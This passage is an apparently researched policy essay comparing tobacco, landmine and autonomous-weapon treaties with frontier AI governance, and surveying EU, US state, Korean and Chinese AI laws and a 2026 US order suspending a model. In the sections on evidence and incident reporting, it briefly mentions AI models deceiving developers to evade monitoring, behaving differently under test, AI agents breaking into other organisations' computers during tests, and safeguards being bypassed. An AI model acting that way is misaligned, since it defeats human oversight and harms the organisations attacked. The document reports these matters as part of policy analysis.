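*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) examines the effect of the treaty itself. It uses figures on cigarettes smoked per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries that account for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a further fall after the treaty was adopted in 2003 would not show that the treaty had an effect. The researchers therefore looked for a faster decline after 2003.

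Hoffman and colleagues mainly used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and tests whether later figures depart from it, either in a single step or in a new slope. They applied it to the yearly change in cigarette consumption and found no significant departure. The best estimate of the step was that the yearly decline became smaller by 24 cigarettes per adult, but the confidence interval ran from 1 cigarette larger to 49 smaller. The conclusion was the same when they moved the starting point to 1999, when work on the treaty began, or to the year the treaty bound each country.

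They also built a model that predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008, world consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, but the gap would have had to reach 364 to fall outside the model's 95 per cent range. The model was too imprecise to detect a modest benefit or harm, so its null result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

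By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the same model predicted, while adults in poor and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that EU entry rules tightened laws in new member states and that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable elsewhere. Companies may also have moved their marketing to countries with weaker laws, in which case the treaty could have done harm there. The study did not test any of these explanations.

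The two studies' results are compatible. Gravely and colleagues compared countries that adopted strict measures with countries that did not. Hoffman and colleagues compared the world before and after the treaty, and most of that world had adopted very little. In 2014, 40 per cent of the countries in Gravely's sample had none of the five measures at the strictest level, and only one had all five. Gravely and colleagues also counted smokers and weighted countries equally, while Hoffman and colleagues counted cigarettes and weighted countries by population.

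Strict measures were also associated with less smoking in countries outside the treaty, although Gravely's sample included only ten of them. The treaty can therefore be credited only with measures that governments would not have passed without it. There is some evidence that it led to such measures. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, accounted for countries' earlier laws, income and state capacity, and found that smoking bans and pictorial warnings were associated with the time since ratification.

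The Framework Convention Alliance replied to Hoffman that a treaty is no "magic bullet". Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon (2019), in *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment*, blamed a lack of money. Poor and middle-income countries were spending at most one US cent per person on tobacco control, when an effective programme cost about eleven cents. This fairly explains the result, but it also supports the main point, that ratification did not bring the money. The ozone treaty had a fund for this purpose.

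Yach, Latif and Yurekli accepted Hoffman's overall conclusion and called for more help with quitting and for less harmful products. Yach had helped to create the convention at WHO, but all three now worked for a foundation that had received $80 million a year from Philip Morris International, which sells such products. The foundation maintains that the company has no say in its work.

Paraje and colleagues later found a more favourable result. They also used an interrupted time series, but aligned it to each country's ratification and looked at people under 25, who are more responsive to prices. In 170 countries, they estimated 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years than earlier trends implied. The confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 47.6 million, so the effect may have been tiny. They left out China, where smoking among the young rose after ratification. They found the largest gains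 in the poorest countries and a slowing decline in smoking in rich ones, almost the reverse of Hoffman's pattern. Across these studies, the evidence that the measures reduce smoking, above all taxes, is much stronger than the evidence that the treaty itself did.

### The treaty in court

The convention's effect on lawsuits is more certain. In 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours from cigarette packets. The parties' guidelines had suggested it in 2008, so this time the national law followed the treaty.

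Four governments challenged the Australian law at the World Trade Organization and lost. Three of them, Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Indonesia, had not joined the convention, but its guidelines still helped Australia as evidence that the law was effective and reasonable. Zhou reports that Uruguay benefited in the same way in defending its packaging laws against an investment claim. Europe, by contrast, had got no help from the Cartagena Protocol in the dispute over modified crops, because its opponents were not parties to it.

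The convention's binding status mattered more in national courts. A Dutch appeal court used the guidelines to interpret Article 8 and struck down the exemption for indoor smoking areas. Sri Lankan judges relied on the convention when they held that a power to require "health warnings" covered pictures. In Australia, ratification probably gave the federal government power over tobacco matters that had belonged to the states, the kind of power the US Congress lacked over match factories in 1912.

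The United States signed the convention in 2004 but never ratified it. This did less damage than its absence from the Cartagena Protocol, because a country's tobacco laws mainly protect its own people. The United States had already cut smoking substantially through its own policies, as had Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, according to *Trend and projection of non-communicable diseases risk factors in Iran*, a study that compares Iran's record with theirs.

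### What fits frontier AI

A country cannot protect itself from frontier AI in this way, because a model trained in a state outside the treaty could cause harm anywhere. An AI treaty would therefore need every leading developer's home state to join, whereas the tobacco convention went ahead without the home state of a leading tobacco company.

Tobacco's demand measures also fit AI badly. Each smoker adds a small share of the total harm, so a tax that deters a tenth of smokers prevents roughly a tenth of the harm. With AI, a single reckless developer or malicious user might do great harm even if most others were deterred. A tax or warning label would also discourage the many people who use AI for good purposes, while tobacco regulators have no comparable beneficial uses to protect.

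The protocol on smuggling is a closer match, even though it has barely been tried. Governments license cigarette-making machines as well as cigarettes, and the UK Government's *Tobacco Illicit Trade Protocol* (2016) consulted on how to control the machines. An AI treaty could require a licence to make or trade advanced chips, checks on buyers and a record of where each chip goes. But it would also have to govern what licensed owners do with their chips, whereas the tobacco protocol only keeps legal goods from leaving the legal trade.

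Negotiators could not copy Article 5.3 in full. Tobacco regulators need little from cigarette companies, while AI regulators depend on developers for access to the models and much of the knowledge needed to test them. Shipton describes a similar problem in the talks on a pandemic treaty, where governments could not shun drug companies because they needed them to make the vaccines. The protocol's rule on tracking would suit AI better. Officials could consult developers only as far as the work required, publish the contacts and keep the final judgement on safety for themselves. Without well-paid technical staff of their own, they would end up leaving that judgement to the developers.

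The guidelines are worth copying because they let the parties add detail as national experience grew. AI guidelines would have to change faster, though. The tobacco parties meet every two years, which Think Global Health argues is already too slow to keep up with electronic cigarettes and heated tobacco.

Negotiators could not yet assemble an AI treaty from tested measures, as they did for tobacco. Governments learned what worked on tobacco by counting smokers for decades, but AI laws are only a few years old, and there is no equivalent of a smoking rate to judge them by. Even for tobacco, Hoffman's team had to rely on newly compiled consumption figures, which they thought the treaty should have required its parties to report. AI negotiators could require such reports from the start, for example on serious incidents, test results and large training runs, so that later reviewers would have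 data to compare.

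## Landmines and autonomous weapons: campaigns with and without visible victims

Nobody knew how many people landmines injured until doctors and human rights groups began counting victims in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, most governments had signed a treaty banning landmines. Many of the same organisations have campaigned since 2013 against weapons that select their own targets. They have used much the same methods, but governments have not agreed on a treaty.

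### From an export moratorium to the Ottawa treaty

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that a person sets off by stepping on it or coming near it. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its protocol on mines let armies keep using them within limits.

The US Congress stopped exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, the same year a few groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The moratorium still let the US army use its own mines. In 1995, Belgium became the first country to ban the mines altogether, giving up a weapon its soldiers might have wanted. Campaigners could then point to a NATO member that had done what they were asking of others. They also published lists of the governments that supported or opposed a ban.

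At France's request, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in 1995 and 1996 to review it. They decided by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. The resulting Amended Protocol II tightened the limits on mines but did not ban them. The Lieber Institute's legal essay *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) concludes that waiting for consensus can mean accepting whatever the most reluctant states will tolerate.

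In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only states that supported a ban could vote in the talks, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended, asked for exceptions and refused to sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and it took effect in 1999.

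### What the survivors proved

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights collected records from field hospitals and reported how many people landmines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs then showed individual victims. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, treats making harm visible as central to such campaigns.

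Landmines were unusually suited to a campaign built around visible victims. They cause a characteristic injury, the loss of a foot or leg, that a surgeon can recognise without knowing which army laid the mine. Mines also go on injuring people for years after a war, so campaigners could blame the weapon itself without taking sides in the conflict. They added up the costs of clearance, artificial limbs and fields that farmers could not plant.

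The evidence was not always even-handed. The campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims, although some of the data pointed the other way.

Campaigners cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, and drew on the support of soldiers, because pictures of survivors did not answer the argument that armies needed mines. In 1996 a group of retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly called for a ban. It is hard to say how much each kind of evidence contributed, but a government moved by the photographs still needed to believe that it could defend itself without mines.

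### Banning an object or limiting its use

Amended Protocol II allowed anti-personnel mines but required armies to mark, fence and monitor minefields, and it restricted mines that did not self-destruct or self-deactivate. To check these rules, an observer would have to reach a minefield during a war and establish whether the fence was standing when the soldiers left, possibly in retreat.

The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. An anti-personnel mine in a warehouse or on a trader's price list is therefore evidence of a possible violation, whatever its owner intends. The treaty allows parties to keep a small number for training in mine clearance, but has no general exception for careful users. Like the Bern convention on matches, it defines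 what it bans by features that an expert can examine.

The treaty's definition excludes mines meant for vehicles, although some of these have fuses so sensitive that a person could set them off. The treaty also has no standing inspectorate. Parties report each year on their stockpiles, and the campaign publishes its own annual survey of who is using, making and clearing mines. This works tolerably well because anti-personnel mines have no civilian use that could explain why a factory is making them.

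### The European withdrawals

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which had invaded Ukraine and had never joined the treaty. Finland and Poland were among the last European states to join, in 2012, which suggests they had long been reluctant to accept the ban.

The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal and keeps a state bound if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends. This rule is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave beforehand. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

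The Lieber Institute essay concludes that humanitarian gains are fragile where a weapon is "already woven into defence planning". This is fair, although the great majority of parties stayed in the treaty. The withdrawals show that 28 years of stigma did not outweigh a threat from a neighbour outside the treaty, but they are weaker evidence about countries that face no invasion and give up little by keeping the ban.

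This problem would be worse for a treaty on frontier AI if a leading developer's home state stayed out. A government that feared a rival's next model could give notice and resume training as soon as the treaty allowed, because it would still have its chips. The states that left the mine ban, by contrast, had destroyed their stockpiles and had to buy or make new mines. A longer notice period would help only if the other parties could find out what the departing state was doing in the meantime.

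### A weapon defined by what it does

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. A long-standing example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters over an area and attacks without further instructions. Governments' working definition resembles one that the US Department of Defense adopted in a 2012 directive and the ICRC later took up, so here too a national policy supplied language for international talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group, describes a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

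Choosing targets autonomously is a function that engineers can add to an existing weapon. A piloted drone and one that picks its own targets may look identical, and the same drone may do either depending on its software and settings. India has argued that states need an agreed definition before they can regulate such weapons. Pakistan and Palestine have answered that autonomy is a capability rather than a class of weapon. Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds precedents for both approaches. Earlier treaties have prohibited physical types of weapon, certain functions, certain effects and certain uses, sometimes in the same treaty. She thinks functions are the most promising basis for regulating autonomous weapons.

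A rule about a function can be written, but it is hard to check. An inspector who examined a drone after an attack would need to know what the operator had seen and decided, and the attacking army would hold those records. The same difficulty makes it hard for campaigners to identify victims, because an explosion causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already "a reality", but even an organisation that had counted mine injuries would struggle to count the injuries these weapons cause.

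The technology also has many civilian uses. Software that recognises objects or steers a vehicle can serve a farm or a warehouse as well as an army. Banning production of the components, as Ottawa banned production of mines, would therefore stop much harmless work. The 2025 draft deals mainly with how armies use the complete weapon, although under it states would also have to refrain from making or acquiring systems they could never use lawfully.

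### Victims and military value

Visible victims do not guarantee a ban, and governments have occasionally agreed on one without them. In October 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them on any scale. The ICRC had brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts for four meetings between 1989 and 1991. It had few casualties to point to, but people could easily imagine going blind. The United States initially opposed a ban, then adopted a policy of not using such lasers and became one of the ban's main supporters.

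The Lieber Institute essay reads this as proof that states can prohibit a weapon if they act before it becomes normal. Bruun offers a less encouraging explanation. The convention's outright prohibitions, she observes, mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest anyway. A comparison with mines and nuclear weapons supports her:

| Weapon | Victims | Value to the major military powers | Result |
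|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Very few | Low | Ban by consensus in 1995 |
| Anti-personnel mines | Many, with a recognisable injury | Disputed | Ban in 1997 without China, India, Russia or the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | Many, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Very high | Ban in 2017 without any nuclear-armed state |
| Autonomous weapons | Few that anyone can identify | High | No treaty by the end of 2026 |

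Four cases are too few to separate the effect of victims from the other differences between them. But they suggest that victims have the most influence on governments that are undecided about a weapon's value, and much less on those that consider it essential. The second group will probably be the larger problem for a treaty on frontier AI, since governments value advanced models for their economies as well as their armies.

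### Rosert and Sauer's remedy

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations now called Stop Killer Robots, took its leading argument from the campaign against landmines. Mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and the coalition warned that autonomous weapons would not be able to either. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Rosert and Sauer, advised the coalition to lead with a different argument.

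They agreed that machines of the time could not reliably recognise civilians, but objected to relying on this argument because better technology might remove the problem. Unlike mines, which will never be able to recognise a child, targeting systems might eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. The argument also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe, and it could lead governments to settle for rules that allow the weapons where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas.

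Rosert and Sauer would base the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. They argue that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life and reduces the person it kills to a data point. This wrongs soldiers as much as civilians, however accurate the weapon is. The argument does not depend on photographs or casualty figures, because the wrong lies in how the decision to kill is made.

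They considered three objections:

- Critics say that the proposal sets morality against law. Rosert and Sauer reply that the two are intertwined, but that leading with the law draws campaigners into technical disputes about what future machines might do.
- To the victim, it may make no difference who or what made the decision. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society whose members no longer carry the burden of killing may lose its restraint.
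- The weapons convention deals with the laws of war, in which dignity has only a small place. They respond that the debate also takes place in the UN General Assembly and among the public. In a German poll of 2018, 71 per cent opposed giving AI control of weapons in war.

Dignity is also a vague term, as they admit, though they point out that lawyers work with equally vague ones, such as proportionality.

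The two later compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied methods suited to recognisable weapons that cause characteristic injuries. Besides the argument from dignity, they recommended two changes. Campaigners should ask for a positive duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and they should press the parties to the weapons convention to vote by majority instead of taking the issue elsewhere.

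Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis has held up well. In September 2026 Russia told a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could do less harm under the laws of war. Rosert and Sauer had expected the argument about civilians to provoke this reply. The evidence is weaker for their remedy, an ethical argument that technical progress would not undermine. The Stop Killer Robots coalition now speaks of "digital dehumanisation", and human control has become central to the talks. But the 2025 draft does not mention dignity, and the ethical argument has not persuaded the states that want the weapons to give up the military advantage.

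### The UN talks up to November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They did not open negotiations at their 2021 review conference because Russia, the United States and others objected. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. The parties told their expert group only to draft "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

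The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The December 2025 draft gives an idea of the report's contents, although delegations changed the text before adopting it. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. Most of its prohibitions applied existing law to the new weapons. It did not include the ban that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want on all systems that target people. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

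In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva open them. The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

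The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* called it a "watered-down mandate". The parties have agreed to draft a text, which is more than they had managed before, but any of the 128 can still stop it from becoming law.

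Mine campaigners left the same forum after one failed conference, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* noted. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised opponents of autonomous weapons against leaving, when only 30 parties supported a ban and no influential government was leading the effort. Support is now much broader. A treaty outside the convention might create a stigma that influences even states that don't join, as the mine treaty did. But diplomats warned in 2021, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, that a ban would be of little use if only countries that did not make the weapons joined. This warning applies even more to frontier AI, because only a few countries can develop it.

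### Evidence without victims for frontier AI

The accidents that advocates of a frontier AI treaty fear most, such as losing control of a powerful model, have not caused a disaster that campaigners could photograph, so campaigners would have to persuade governments with other evidence.

Developers can testify about what they have built and what worries them. The retired generals played a similar role in the mine campaign, and were convincing partly because they had used mines and had nothing to gain from a ban. An AI executive who warns of danger may also be advertising a product's power or hoping for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Employees have less to gain, but confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. Executives and employees are also usually predicting events, whereas the generals were describing past wars. Tens of thousands of researchers and other public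 figures have signed open letters against autonomous weapons since 2015, but the leading military powers still oppose a binding treaty.

Published test results can show a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. Governments do not always wait for casualties, since the ozone negotiators acted on calculations. But nobody can convert a test score into an expected number of deaths. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and developers run many of the tests themselves.

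Rosert and Sauer's warning about technical progress helps campaigners decide which results to rely on. If they argue that a model is dangerous because it fails a safety test, the developer can undercut the argument by training the next one to pass. By contrast, evidence that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon supports an argument that gets stronger as models improve, unless safeguards improve as quickly. The appeal to dignity is harder to apply to frontier AI, since training a model does not treat anyone as an object. A closer equivalent would be the principle that people should not build what they cannot control, which resembles the case for banning superintelligence.

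Recorded incidents, such as the cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, are the closest equivalent to the field hospital reports. But an incident in which nobody was hurt is easy to dismiss, and a company can fix the particular fault and declare the matter closed. Small failures also prove little about how likely a large one is.

The bigger weakness is that the evidence of an AI incident is usually in the developer's own logs, whereas the surgeons who treated and recorded mine injuries did not work for the manufacturers. The Lieber Institute essay suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons should require logs and the sharing of information after an attack. Campaigners for an AI treaty would need such records before the treaty existed, to argue for it. They would therefore depend on national laws that make developers report serious incidents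 and let outside investigators examine the logs.

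## National laws on frontier AI and what they regulate

The European Union and California already require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. South Korea and China also have laws on advanced or generative AI. Treaty negotiators could use any of these six laws as a model.

### One template in three American states

Congress has left frontier AI largely to the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. New York's governor then negotiated amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute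 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, using the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. For example, the law covers a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. A company that adapts another company's model becomes a "frontier developer" only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so the law does not cover most models adapted this way.

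Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York originally defined a large developer by its computing power, but switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue test exempts start-ups from these duties, but also any well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue. Such a laboratory would still have to publish a basic description of its model and report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

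A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages internal use of the model. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

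The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

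Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the term is defined narrowly. It covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests may well have met none of these criteria.

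### What New York and Illinois added

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. The act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for its costs and lets it write further reporting rules. From 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

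Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028, and California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

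The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed sets out how the audit was meant to work. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. State officials also receive the redacted report, so they would know less than the auditor.

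The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as shipowners do with classification societies. There may not be enough qualified auditors. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 so that the profession could grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the audits, and Illinois will need auditors two years earlier than that draft would have.

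### The EU, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

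Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that American companies have signed. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. It gives companies five days to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, a case that the American definitions leave out.

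South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services date from August 2023 and have no compute threshold. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures focus more on what the service produces, including political content, than on the dangers that concern the American states.

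| Law | Who is covered | Before training | Before or at release | After an incident | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, document both | Report without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
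| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | No filing | Publish a framework and a transparency report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
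| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee (Senate text) | As in California, with the framework due from 2028 (Senate text) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life (Senate text) | Private auditor from 2028; state emergency agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP, for the safety duties | No filing | Assess and reduce risks; submit results | Keep a system for monitoring and responding to incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
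| China Interim Measures | Public generative AI services, whatever their size | Use lawful training data | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could influence opinion | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model, report it | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |

### Where the laws agree and differ

Five of the six laws use computing power to identify the most important models, but the European threshold is a tenth of the others. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has strict duties in Europe but none under the frontier rules in California or South Korea. Negotiators could set a treaty threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and let parties adopt lower ones, much as the tobacco negotiators accommodated both Canadian and European warning labels.

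The penalties differ far more. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is 3 per cent of revenue, or $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. South Korea's is less than one engineer's annual salary. The state fines alone give a large developer little reason to comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation or avoid stricter laws.

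None of these laws would do much to restrain a government that trained a dangerous model itself, which is what other governments might fear most. The state definitions of catastrophic risk exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", and the European and Korean laws exempt military and national security uses. China's measures do not cover models kept out of public use. A treaty would have to add obligations on states, for which these laws offer no precedent.

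The state laws also offer a way to connect different sets of rules, by accepting compliance with one as compliance with another. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that declares it will follow the federal rule is then treated as complying with California's. The Illinois Senate's text accepts a federal equivalent only if it also requires independent audits. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would treat developers that agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements as meeting the bill's publication duties. It would also shield those developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly.

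Parties to a treaty could recognise each other's laws in the same way, so that a developer would not have to write six versions of one report. They would need to agree on a minimum standard first, or developers would choose the weakest law that counted as equivalent.

### Rules on the product and on its making

Most of the duties in these laws are production rules. Developers must secure unreleased weights, test models, assess the risks of internal use and, in Europe, document the training data. But none of the six laws limits how much computing power a developer may use or requires approval before a training run. New York comes closest, since a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop a model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact people, and the Act does not let officials reject it on the grounds that the planned model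 looks dangerous.

There are fewer product rules. Transparency reports work somewhat like product labels, since a developer must produce one each time it releases a new model. China restricts what a service may produce, however it was built. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act contains no such ban.

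Without that ban, the American state laws set no limit on how much danger a developer may create. Each company writes its own framework of thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. This lets the rules keep up with the technology without new legislation, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. A treaty that copied this approach would hold each developer to a different standard, and governments could not easily tell whether their rivals' companies had accepted comparable limits.

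### The Fable 5 order

The federal government has meanwhile acted through orders and agreements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop access to a model already on the market.

The model was Fable 5, from the American developer Anthropic. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. The department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real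 time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do the same tasks and that defenders used them routinely, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July after promising to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private, so other developers have no rule to follow.

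The order shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers. The order could not have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded. A treaty could therefore include an emergency power to suspend a model, but drafters would need to fill several gaps that the Fable 5 case exposed.

A treaty would need criteria that distinguish a fault the developer can patch from an emergency. The dispute over Fable 5 suggests that it should also compare a model with its competitors, because suspending one model achieves little if others offer the same ability. Under the June order, classified benchmarks determine which models are reviewed. The Atlantic Council concedes that some technical details may have to stay secret, but a secret standard would be especially awkward in a treaty. Other parties could not tell whether a government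 had suspended a model because it was dangerous or because it came from a foreign competitor.

The scope of an order also has to match what the developer can carry out. The Commerce Department's order targeted foreigners but also cut off Americans. An order that cut off only foreigners would raise a different problem for a treaty, since one party would be withdrawing a service from every other party's citizens. The affected governments should at least receive notice and the reasons.

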